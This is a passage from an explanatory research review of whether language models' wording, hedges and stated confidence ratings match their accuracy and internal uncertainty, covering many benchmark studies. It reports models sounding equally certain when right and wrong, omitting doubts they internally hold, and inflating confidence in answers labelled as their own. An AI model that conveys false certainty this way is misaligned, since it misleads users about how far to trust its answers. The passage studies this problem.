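Tao and colleagues gave their one-sentence prompt to a wider range of models, most of which used little or no reasoning. On SimpleQA, eight of eleven models had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.55, which is close to chance. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4 at 0.62 and two small models, GPT-5 nano at 0.69 and GPT-5 mini at 0.76.

GPT-5 mini scored lower on two other sets of factual questions, with 0.54 on NQ-Open, which is easier than SimpleQA, and 0.57 on PopQA. Tao and colleagues count a refusal as zero confidence, so a model that often declines hard questions can score well even if the answers it does give all sound alike. This probably raised GPT-5 mini's score on SimpleQA. In contrast, gpt-oss-120b scored lowest on SimpleQA, with 0.47, compared with 0.63 on NQ-Open and 0.68 on PopQA, so a single question set is not enough to characterize a model's tone.

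All the models were poorly calibrated. Excluding refusals, the average gap between how certain a model's answers sounded and how often they were right ranged from 30 to 78 percentage points on SimpleQA. For the four models also tested on NQ-Open, the gap on that dataset ranged from 25 to 44 points.

Two studies from 2026 cover later frontier models, though neither coded tone as carefully as Sadi and colleagues. In *MRI-Eval*, Radau (2026) put 1,365 questions about magnetic resonance imaging to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the older open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. The models answered in their own words, and Grok marked the answers against a key. Across all 5,460 answers, hedging language such as "maybe" or "possibly" did not predict errors, with an AUROC of about 0.50 (chance level) for every model.

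This result is striking because the models' accuracy varied so much by topic. Claude Opus 4.6 got 95.5 percent of the questions about tissue relaxation and image contrast right, but only 26.6 percent of those about operating GE scanners. It could have reached an AUROC of about 0.72 by hedging every answer about scanner operation and no others, without identifying which individual answers were wrong. Its hedges did not reflect even this difference between topics. In a typical mistake, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the general term GRAPPA for a method of speeding up scans, when the correct answer was GE's own term, ARC.

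Radau ran the hedging analysis after the main study and barely describes the method, so it is unclear how many hedges there were or how well the search detected them. If the models almost never hedged, that alone would put the AUROC close to 0.50. Radau also told the models which scanner to assume in the GE questions. This cut the share of replies that declined to answer for lack of context from 1.7 percent to 0.07 percent, a change too small to explain the result.

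In *Can Foundation Models Hear What Made That Sound?* (2026), Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues played 2,242 short recordings to four Gemini models. Each model had to write out its reasoning and then choose from 23 possible sources, such as a police siren or a mechanical doorbell. A smaller Gemini model then rated how confident each reply sounded, based only on its wording. It gave the highest rating to 92.1 percent of the wrong answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, 97.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 99.9 percent from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 100 percent from Gemini 3.5 Flash.

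Abdoli and colleagues conclude that the wording does not reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones, although they publish no matching rate for right answers. Ordinarily that would be a serious gap, since a model could sound confident when wrong and still more confident when right. Here the rates for wrong answers are so high that they settle the matter. If a share *h* of wrong answers gets the highest rating, the best possible case is that every right answer gets it too, and then

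$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{h}{2}$$

The limit is 0.54 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.50 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The rating is the weak point because the models had to commit to one option, and an automatic rater may score that final choice as confident even if the model expressed doubts first.

Some models point out problems without being asked. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) measured how often wrong replies to unanswerable questions at least mentioned what was wrong with the question. Claude did so in 69.7 percent of its wrong replies, GPT in 60.4 percent, DeepSeek in 53.3 percent, Mistral in 47.4 percent and Phi in 42.2 percent. All are far above the 5.7 percent of answers in which the open-weight models acknowledged a missing detail. However, the study is about "repair", the back-and-forth by which speakers fix a misunderstanding, so some of the warnings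 may have followed an objection from the user. The rates show that models can adjust their wording to an obvious flaw in a question, but not whether a warning separates right answers from wrong ones, because an unanswerable question has no right answer.

### Does tone stay constant?

Radau concludes that right and wrong answers sounded equally confident, and Yona and colleagues had earlier found that unprompted answers were almost uniformly decisive. But the open-weight models studied by Sadi and colleagues, taken together, hedged wrong answers more than twice as often as right ones. In measurements so far, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the Gemini models used nearly the same tone for right and wrong answers. Those measurements all rely on automatic scoring, which could easily miss a small difference.

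Where hedged and unhedged answers differ in accuracy, the difference is too small to rely on. The models in the study by Sadi and colleagues gave 1,169 answers, of which 44 percent were wrong. A reader who rejected every hedged answer would have discarded about 128 wrong answers and 72 right ones, and 40 percent of the remaining answers would still have been wrong.

The rest of an answer's wording can be more informative than its hedges. On the sound recordings, the Gemini models were right 68 to 79 percent of the time when they made a quick overall judgment, but only 40 to 59 percent of the time when they analyzed pitch and timbre in detail. Abdoli and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to analyze sounds that were hard to identify. A long analysis therefore indicated a higher risk of error, even when its conclusion was worded confidently.

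Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, trained a separate model to read a question and a reply and estimate whether the reply was correct. The replies came from seven models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. On replies it had not seen, the estimator reached an AUROC of 0.86. Deleting the hedge words from every reply raised the score by 0.0015, and inserting extra hedges lowered it by 0.0185, so the estimator evidently did not need hedges to detect errors. It also ranked right answers above wrong ones when different models had answered the same question, which shows that it was not just picking out hard questions. However, its score is not a measure of tone, because the estimator is itself a language model with some knowledge of the subjects. It can sometimes recognize a false answer by its content, which a reader who doesn't know the subject cannot do.

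## Tests in which models are asked to say how sure they are

Models rarely say how sure they are unless asked, so their ordinary answers give researchers little to study. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine models an ordinary multiple-choice prompt in 2023, only 5 percent of the answers contained any words of doubt or certainty. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the share to 16 percent, and asking outright for such words raised it to 65 percent. These requests give researchers far more to study, but how often a model comments on its own certainty then depends largely on the prompt.

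### The 47 percent figure

Zhou and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA-2 and Anthropic's Claude families. They put 284 questions from MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on 57 subjects, to each model under 49 different prompts, for a total of about 125,000 queries. Answers with boosters (expressions of certainty) were right 53 percent of the time and answers with hedges (expressions of doubt) 32 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A booster was therefore a weak sign of a better answer.

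The remaining 47 percent is the error rate for exam answers that contained an explicit booster, nearly always because the prompt had asked for such words. It excludes plain statements, which readers in the same study trusted about as much as answers with boosters. Other writers often quote the figure as the rate at which chatbots are wrong when they sound confident, which is a much broader claim.

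The other published figures allow a rough estimate of what the plain statements would add. Boosted answers made up about 20 percent of all answers and 17 percent of all wrong ones, which implies that the models were right about 45 percent of the time, both overall and when they used neither a hedge nor a booster. Counting the answers with neither as confident would put the confident error rate slightly above 50 percent, although this group also includes phrases that fell between hedges and boosters. If hedged answers, answers with neither, and boosted answers are treated as three levels of confidence, the AUROC is about 0.56, the same as Sadi and colleagues found for unprompted answers from much newer models.

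The 47 percent error rate among answers with boosters (words that express certainty) was measured on models that got 45 percent of the questions right. It does not apply to models that get most of them right. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured 83 percent accuracy on MMLU for Qwen3 30B, a mid-sized open model. If that model used boosters at random, 17 percent of its boosted answers would be wrong. The share could reach 47 percent only if the model used boosters more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

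Of the 49 prompts, 24 let the model choose between a hedge and a booster, but another 16 dictated the tone, in opposing pairs. In one pair, the first prompt began "Using expressions of certainty, explain your thought process", and the other asked for expressions of uncertainty. A model that follows an instruction to sound certain uses boosters on right and wrong answers alike, which pulls the accuracy of boosted answers towards the overall average. The gap between 53 and 32 percent might have been wider if the models had always had a choice.

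Other features of the data could have widened the accuracy gap between answers with hedges and answers with boosters. One of the most common hedges was "I cannot provide a definitive answer", and some replies containing it may not have picked an option. If those replies were counted as wrong, hedged answers would look less accurate. About a ninth of the uses of the 20 most common boosters were labels such as "certainty level: high", which are closer to explicit confidence ratings than to an assertive tone.

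### Whether a phrase keeps its accuracy

Liu, Zong and colleagues asked models to give an answer followed by exactly one confidence marker of their own choosing. They tested seven models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o, on seven question sets covering general facts, common sense, mathematics, medicine and law. Forecasts based on each marker's past accuracy were off by an average of 8 percentage points within a question set and 18 points across sets.

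The first of those numbers is less impressive than it looks, because markers that all had the same accuracy would also produce a small error. The differences in accuracy between markers matter more, and they were fairly small. Among markers that occurred at least 100 times, accuracy within a question set had a standard deviation of about 12 percent of its average. The accuracy of a single marker varied about twice as much from one question set to another, by about 24 percent of its average.

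Liu, Zong and colleagues also criticize the models because they almost never had a marker with an accuracy below 10 percent. This is unfair, because three of the seven question sets had yes-or-no answers, so a pure guess would be right half the time. On those sets, a model whose "I have no idea" answers were right only 10 percent of the time would be systematically choosing the wrong option.

The order of the markers is a better test, since a reader could still use phrases whose accuracy varied as long as answers marked "fairly certain" were always right more often than those marked "possibly". The order hardly carried over between question sets, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.21 and was no higher than 0.37 for any model. The average stayed at 0.21 when the researchers kept only markers that occurred at least 100 times, so small samples don't explain the result. More accurate models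 had steadier markers. Predicting a marker's accuracy from another question set gave an error of 12 points for GPT-4o and 25 for the much weaker Mistral 7B. Liu and Cohan later found similar crowding among the phrases of 13 newer models, including GPT-5, when they measured each phrase by the model's internal confidence instead of its accuracy.

### Phrases for probabilities the model is given

Models might use these phrases loosely because they poorly understand what the phrases mean. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested this by supplying the probabilities. They showed nine models lists of 100 simulated risk estimates, presented for example as the chance of a flood or of a patient having cancer. The model had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for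 how certain the estimate was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

When the researchers repeated a prompt ten times, six of the nine models scored above 0.8 out of 1 for consistency in choosing a likelihood phrase, and GPT-5.4 never varied. But *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* found that a model's consistency with itself was only loosely related to how well its probability words were calibrated. It also found that models largely rank these words in the same order as people do but assign them different probabilities.

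In the risk test, models that used phrases consistently did not always match them to the right probabilities. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored whether stronger phrases went with higher probabilities, and deducted points for phrases the model never used. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, followed by two Qwen3 models at 0.78 and 0.70. The other six scored lower. To check whether the phrases also matched the right numbers, the researchers compared the models' choices with published expert ranges for each phrase. GPT-5.4 was off by an average of 8 percentage points, while seven of the other models were off by 24 to 41.

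The phrases the models used for uncertainty fitted much worse. No model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37, because the models used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" whatever the numbers were. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that even the strongest models lack reliable words for this kind of uncertainty.

The test was harsher than that conclusion allows for. Based on the formula for the simulated estimates, their standard deviation ranged from less than 1 to about 7 percentage points. No spread in that range justifies the phrase "completely uncertain", yet a model lost points for never using it. A model that used three of the seven phrases in perfect order could have scored no more than about 0.65. The main score also ranked the cases by a sample-size setting in the simulation instead of by how widely the estimates were spread. When the researchers ranked them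 by spread, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still well below its score for likelihood.

For GPT-5.4, at least, vocabulary does not seem to be the main obstacle. It can choose a suitable phrase for an 85 percent risk, but in Radau's test its hedges did not separate right answers about MRI from wrong ones. The risk test leaves out a step that ordinary answers require, since a model answering a factual question has to estimate its own chance of being right before it can describe it. (The fixed list of phrases also made the task easier than writing freely.)

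### Ratings of answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models how confident they were that a given answer to an MMLU question was correct. They presented the same answer as coming from either the user or the model, using the labels that chat software attaches to each part of a conversation. They did this for all four options, so the answer labeled as the model's was often one it would not have chosen.

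Models gave higher ratings to answers that appeared under their own label. The table shows the average rise in percentage points.

| How the researchers measured confidence | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of replying "true" when asked if the answer is correct | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Percentage from 0 to 100 | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| One of seven labels, from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

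The open models differed widely. With labels, the rise was 46 points for Qwen3 30B and less than 3 for Llama 3.1 70B. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options, where the average rises were between 8 and 20 points.

Only one of the four options is correct, so a model's confidence ratings for them should add up to 100 percent, but the average totals were higher. They ranged from 198 to 315 percent under the model's own label, depending on the method, and from 135 to 243 percent under the user's label.

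The confidence ratings for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues infer that confidence was largely independent of accuracy. Their evidence is a plot that pools all six models, without an AUROC for any of them. If some models rate everything high and others rate everything low, pooling can hide a difference between the ratings each model gives its right and wrong answers.

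Llama 3.1 70B was an exception in the paper's error scores when tested outside the chat format, where its probabilities of "true" had a mean squared error of 0.103. When one option in four is right, ratings unrelated to correctness have a mean squared error of at least 0.1875, so this model could tell many right answers from wrong ones. In the chat format its error was 0.183, only slightly below that minimum.

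These results concern stated confidence, not tone. The answer was the same under both labels, so its wording could not have caused the difference in ratings. A rating depends partly on who appears to have given the answer. Ratings were higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, as it does when someone asks a chatbot "How sure are you?" about its last reply.

### Words compared with numbers

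*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 papers published since 2022 on how models express uncertainty, and found that most relied on prompting and recorded only numerical answers. Researchers have grouped numerical and verbal answers together from early on. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) treated "61%" and "medium confidence" as two versions of the same thing.

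Numerical confidence ratings are popular partly because they are easy to score. Researchers usually have to convert phrases expressing confidence into numbers first, as *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. This conversion adds its own error.

In the largest direct comparison, the wording of a model's response separated right answers from wrong ones better, on average, than the model's numeric confidence rating. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU with up to ten options per question. In a single prompt, they asked for a short explanation, an answer, a confidence rating from 0 to 100, and precise hedging wherever the model was unsure. They then removed the rating and had another model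 judge how certain the rest sounded. The table gives the AUROC of each signal for six of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Words | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 25% | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43% | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Grok 3 | 77% | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 85% | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The advantage of words over numbers comes mostly from weak models and is partly misleading. Small models often failed to follow the instructions, and the judge tended to rate such replies as uncertain. Most of these replies were also wrong, so the judge's ratings matched accuracy because it was detecting confusion rather than doubt. Among the strong models, words and numbers did about equally well, but the judge still read the whole explanation, so it could have reacted to shaky reasoning as well as to hedges.

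Liu, Zong and colleagues report that, within a question set, every model conveyed its confidence more accurately in words than in numbers, but by their own figures GPT-4o did worse with words, with an average error of 8.6 points compared with 7.6 for numbers. The comparison also favored words, because the researchers used thousands of graded questions to work out how accurate answers with each verbal marker were, but used the models' numbers without adjustment. Correcting the numbers with the same questions would probably have narrowed or closed the gap.

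Results vary a good deal by model and subject. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44 percent. In some tests, hedges and boosters matched correctness perfectly, while in others boosters appeared more often with wrong answers than with right ones. A result from a single prompt or question set is therefore weak evidence about a model in general.

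In the study of ordinary tone, numerical ratings are useful mainly for showing what a model could convey. GPT-5's ratings on SimpleQA were a fair guide to its accuracy but its unprompted wording was not, so the model had information that its prose left out. Requested hedges are closer to ordinary prose, and they show how a model chooses among phrases when it has to use one.

Strong models' wording scored around 0.75 on MMLU-Pro when they were asked to hedge, while most models' wording was close to chance on SimpleQA when they were not asked. The request may not explain the difference, because the tests differed in other ways. On MMLU-Pro the models explained their reasoning first and chose from listed options. Tao, Dong and colleagues also found that wording was a better guide to accuracy in subjects that depend on reasoning, such as mathematics, than in subjects that depend on knowledge,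 such as law and history, and SimpleQA is almost entirely a test of knowledge. Separating these causes would take an experiment that gave the same models the same questions with and without the request to hedge, and scored both sets of answers in the same way.

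## Comparisons of wording with the model's own uncertainty

When a model firmly states a falsehood, its internal confidence in the answer may have been high, or it may have been low without the wording showing it. Comparing tone with accuracy cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers also compare tone with internal confidence, which they usually estimate by asking the model the same question many times.

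Studies usually compare the tone of one answer with the share of about 20 randomly sampled answers that do not contradict it. The first answer is typically generated by always picking the most likely token. Yona and colleagues count contradictions instead of requiring all the answers to mean the same thing. A model that gives Barack Obama's birthplace as "Hawaii" half the time and "Honolulu, Hawaii" the other half would fail the stricter test, although its answers do not contradict each other.

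They also argue that a model's wording is better judged against its own uncertainty than against the truth. To match the truth, a model would have to know which of its answers are right, and models are worst at this when a warning matters most. A model can, in principle, always access its own uncertainty. They add that a model that had absorbed a conspiracy theory in training would misrepresent its own state if it hedged when stating the theory. This second argument matters little to readers, who want to know whether the theory is true. But comparing a model's wording with its uncertainty does show whether it leaves out doubts it could have expressed.

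### Short factual answers

Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Google's Gemini. They used 932 questions from PopQA, many of them about obscure films and people, and a similar number from Natural Questions, a collection of real user queries. When the prompt asked only for a full answer in at most one sentence, none of the models expressed any uncertainty. Yet even the most consistent model's internal confidence averaged only about 0.8 on PopQA. The cMFG scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 that a model gets for never hedging.

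The researchers then added instructions about uncertainty. The table gives the cMFG scores of the two strongest models.

| Added instruction | GPT-4, PopQA | Gemini Ultra, PopQA | GPT-4, Natural Questions | Gemini Ultra, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Be less specific when unsure | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Hedge when unsure | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
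| Hedge when unsure, with four examples | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The best score, 0.70, came from Gemini Ultra on one question set. Adding examples brought its score back down to 0.53, although it helped GPT-4 on the same set. A model that hedges without regard to its confidence could also score 0.70, so the score does not show that the hedges were in the right places. Yona and colleagues plotted decisiveness against internal confidence for two of the best combinations and found only a weak relation.

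The results without added instructions are more reliable than those from the hedging prompts. Gemini Ultra judged the decisiveness of every answer, including its own, and a later check found that scores from the judging prompt agreed poorly with people's readings of hedges. This matters little for answers without hedges, but it could have hidden part of a real relation between wording and uncertainty in the answers to the hedging prompts.

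Those prompts could also change the answer itself. Asked who wrote the screenplay for *The Dress*, one model answered Harold Pinter. After seeing examples of hedging, it replied that it was "probably Alex van Warmerdam". With the two hedging prompts, models declined to answer 8 to 10 percent of questions, up from 1 percent, and the scores exclude those questions. A higher score may therefore reflect changed or excluded answers as well as better wording.

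### More models and more kinds of question

*MetaFaith*, by Liu and colleagues, repeated the comparison with 16 models and ten question sets, using 1,000 questions from each large set. The models included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and open models with up to 72 billion parameters. The questions covered trivia, science, mathematics and common sense, and some had no answer. The researchers used a plain prompt and four others that asked for uncertainty in different ways.

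With the plain prompt, the models' average cMFG scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and many answers sounded almost completely certain even when the model's repeated answers conflicted. With the best prompt for each model and question set, the averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. These prompts were chosen after the scores were known, so the second range is somewhat higher than a user could expect.

Liu and colleagues interpret averages below 0.5 as worse than a random level of decisiveness. This is probably a mistake, because levels of internal confidence that never occur can distort the score. For example, GPT-4o mini averages 0.45 only because it scored 0.00 on HaluEval, one of the ten question sets. It averages 0.50 on the other nine, which is the score for never hedging.

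In a statistical model of all 800 scores, the four prompts, each wording the request for uncertainty differently, had nearly equal effects, and model size had only a slight effect. With the best prompts, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models had average scores of 0.59 at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.61 at 7 billion and 0.62 at 72 billion.

A model that cannot identify individual doubtful answers might still hedge more on subjects where it is less consistent. Liu and colleagues tested this by correlating average decisiveness with average internal confidence across question sets. For 14 of the 16 models, the rank correlation was between −0.22 and 0.23, too weak to distinguish from chance. The exceptions were the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.65, and an early training stage of Tulu 3 8B, at 0.40.

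These correlations may understate the relation between decisiveness and internal confidence. The published p-values imply about 50 data points per model, so each correlation apparently pools the five prompts. Asking a model to hedge makes its answers less decisive without necessarily changing its internal confidence, so mixing answers with and without that request would weaken any measured correlation between the two.

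### Explanations of political claims

Deliberate changes in tone are a more serious problem in part of the study by Ghafouri and colleagues. They had GPT-4 judge whether political statements were true, explain each verdict and rate its own uncertainty. The statements came from LIAR, a collection of 12,800 claims checked by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The researchers adjusted the ratings to fit GPT-4's accuracy on a separate set of claims and called the result "internal certainty". This measure is therefore a corrected form of stated confidence, not an estimate from repeated answers.

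One study trained GPT-4o to score tone, using texts that 14 people had rated for assertiveness. The rank correlation between certainty and assertiveness was 0.3. The certainty scores were widely spread, while the assertiveness scores clustered around the middle of the scale.

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked 467 people in the United States to rate the assertiveness of four explanations each. Across this set, certainty had a correlation of 0.05 with the automatic assertiveness score and 0.15 with the human ratings. But the set included two GPT-4o rewrites of each original explanation, and both kept the original's certainty score. One was less assertive, written as if by someone unfamiliar with the topic, and the other was more assertive, written in the voice of "a confident CEO".

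| Explanations | Certainty and automatic score | Certainty and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All three versions together | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Rewritten to be less assertive | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| Original | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Rewritten to be more assertive | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Rewriting an explanation changes its tone but not the certainty score, which weakens the correlation between them even if the original wording followed certainty closely. The correlation of 0.05 is therefore weak evidence about how GPT-4 words its own explanations. The originals alone are better evidence, but the published p-values suggest there were only about 80. A correlation of 0.14 in a sample of that size is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.35, so it does not conflict with the 0.3 from the larger set.

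The certainty scale may also have distorted the result. One appendix plots "certainty" as the probability that a claim is true, and another treats scores near 50 out of 100 as those where GPT-4 was most likely to lack information. A score near zero would then mean that GPT-4 was confident the claim was false. The method description does not mention converting the scores before comparing them with tone. If the researchers did not convert them, a firm and well-founded rejection of a false claim would have counted as a mismatch, and the true relation could be stronger than 0.3.

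### Hedges by the model's own standard

All these comparisons judge decisiveness by how people read the words. Liu and Cohan instead tested whether models are consistent by their own standards, using the average internal confidence behind each marker. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several sizes of Qwen3, on 11 question sets, and told each to use at most one marker per sentence when it was uncertain. They kept the markers that appeared at least ten times, counting the absence of a hedge as a marker, and used the averages to predict the model's internal confidence in new sentences.

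The predictions were off by 8 to 16 percentage points on new questions from the same set, depending on the model, and by 12 to 29 points on questions from other sets. For 12 of the 13 models, average confidence varied more across question sets for the same marker than across markers within the same set. Knowing the subject of the question could therefore matter more for interpreting a hedge than knowing which hedge the model used.

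Small prediction errors do not by themselves show that a model uses its markers well. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors on new questions from the same set, but they also had the least variation between markers. If every marker goes with nearly the same confidence, the average for any one marker will predict the others fairly well.

The order of the markers appears more stable, with a rank correlation of at least 0.68 between question sets for 11 of the 13 models. Much of this correlation came from the difference between hedged and plain statements, as the results without plain statements show for the five models in the table.

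| Model | Rank correlation with plain statements | Rank correlation without them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |

A simple calculation shows how one marker can have such a large effect. Suppose that two question sets share n markers, that plain statements always rank highest, and that the hedges fall in random order. The expected rank correlation is then

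$$E[\rho] = \frac{3}{n+1}$$

With five markers, that is 0.5, even though the order of the hedges carries no information. Most models in the table do better than random when plain statements are excluded, but apart from Qwen3 1.7B, they distinguish hedged from unhedged answers much more reliably than one hedge from another.

Larger models may have a few distinct levels of doubt. Liu and Cohan plotted the average confidence of each marker and found that the averages tended to form several clear groups, close together, for larger models, but mostly one group for smaller models. A marker's average confidence also tended to be higher on question sets where the model was more accurate, with correlations of 0.6 or more for eight models. "Probably" would then express more confidence on an easy set than on a hard one, much as answers containing a given marker are more accurate on easier sets.

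Liu and Cohan also tried a prompt of the type developed for *MetaFaith*, which raises cMFG scores. The prompt made the markers less distinct for all four models they tested. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the variation between markers fell from 22 to 15 percent of their average, and for Llama 3.1 8B, from 29 to 13 percent. A prompt can therefore improve agreement with human readings while making the markers less able to distinguish the model's own levels of confidence.

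### Ratings compared with answer probabilities

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* is the largest comparison by number of models, covering 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families. Its "linguistic confidence" is a rating from 0 to 10 that the model gives alongside its answer, not the answer's tone. The paper compares this rating with the probability the model assigned to the option it chose, on eight tasks with fixed options.

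Within a single combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation between ratings and probabilities averaged only 0.135. This is the correlation that matters to a reader deciding whether to trust a particular answer. When the researchers averaged the ratings and probabilities for each combination and compared those averages, the correlation was 0.48. Most of the difference arises because instruction-tuned models tend to have higher ratings and higher probabilities than base models, so combining the two types creates a trend. The correlation between averages was 0.26 among base models alone and almost exactly zero among instruction-tuned models.

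The correlations are weak partly because the probabilities and ratings vary little. Larger instruction-tuned models often assigned a probability near 1 to their choice and gave a rating near the top of the scale. Models with more varied ratings tended to have higher correlations, although their ratings also tended to be further from their probabilities.

Irrelevant text also changed the ratings. The researchers put criticism, praise or nonsense (such as "Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy") before the question. All three raised the models' ratings and weakened their correlation with the probabilities. Even telling a model that its previous responses were totally wrong tended to make it rate its next answer more highly.

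For two other tasks with free-form answers, the researchers sampled five answers per question and calculated semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and is higher when they are spread over more groups. The confidence ratings tracked semantic entropy more closely on trivia questions than on questions about a passage in a conversation. Like the results for fixed options, these concern stated confidence, so the figure of 0.135 does not measure how closely a model's prose follows its uncertainty.

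### What agreement between samples misses

Estimates of internal confidence also contain errors. If a model has a 5 percent chance of giving an answer other than its usual one on each sample, all 20 samples will agree about 36 percent of the time, since 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.36. The model's internal confidence will then appear to be 1 instead of 0.95.

The estimate also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favors likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. At 0.5, it squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 80 and 20 percent then becomes

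$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.94$$

for the more likely one, so the same model looks much more certain. For *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues collected the comparison answers with beam search, which looks for the most probable texts instead of drawing at random. Each text then counts equally, so a remote alternative can lower the estimate as much as a likely one.

A model can answer consistently and still be uncertain. Bartsch, Jorgensen and Rosati (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, tested models on questions with more than one correct answer. On average, the models were consistent 67 to 82 percent of the time, but they usually assigned significant token probability to other answers.

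The most serious limitation is that a model can repeat the same error every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that keeps the same meaning across the original reply and 15 further samples. On SciQ, a set of science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models improve, sampling may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

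In tests on four models, semantic entropy separated right answers from inconsistent errors well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, mostly below chance. These low scores largely follow from the definition of self-consistent errors, which never vary between samples, while right answers sometimes do. Such errors resemble the "honest mistakes" that Yona, Geva and Matias describe, which even a faithfully calibrated model would state firmly.

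Step-by-step reasoning seems to make wrong answers agree more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Each version answered every problem eight times. Althoubi then calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, would be identical:

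$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here n is the number of wrong answers and n<sub>a</sub> is the number that give answer a. If six of the eight answers are wrong, and four give one value and two give another, C is (12 + 2) / 30, or about 0.47.

Reasoning raised this figure in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five sets of problems), by a median of 0.13. On one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model. The increase remained when Althoubi compared only problems that both versions often got wrong. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems that a model got wrong more than half the time, from 37 to 14 percent on average. But the remaining errors looked more like settled beliefs, so sampling agreement is likely to overstate how well-founded a reasoning model's firm answers are. Both models come from one family, and the size of the effect may differ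 in others.

Agreement between a model's answers can come from the order of the options. Althoubi describes work by Ding (2026) in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48 percent of hard science questions where more than 80 percent of its answers agreed. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the most common answer fell from 50 to 29 percent, which suggests that some of the agreement came from the model's tendency to choose options in certain positions. The 48 percent figure is approximate because the data came from students' separate runs, with no record of the exact model version.

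Other measures can detect some of the errors that sampling misses. Tan and colleagues also showed each model its own answer and recorded the probability it assigned to that answer being true. This probability detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75, higher than that of semantic entropy for all but one combination of model and question set. Some models therefore had information that could have justified a hedge, even when they gave the same wrong answer 16 times in a row.

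## What models' internal activity shows about expressed confidence

A model may contain information about its likely errors that people can't get from its wording or by comparing its repeated answers to the same question. Researchers look for this information in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token.

Each layer of a model produces a list of activations, *h*, which may contain several thousand numbers. To read a signal from this list, researchers usually fit a linear probe. They record the activations for many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and find the weights *w* and constant *b* that best separate the two groups:

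$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

The weights define a direction, and the score rises as the activations move along it. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test for an effect on behavior, researchers use steering, which means adding a direction *v* to the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here α sets the strength of the push. The direction is often the average activations for high-confidence answers minus the average for low-confidence ones.

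### How much activations reveal about errors

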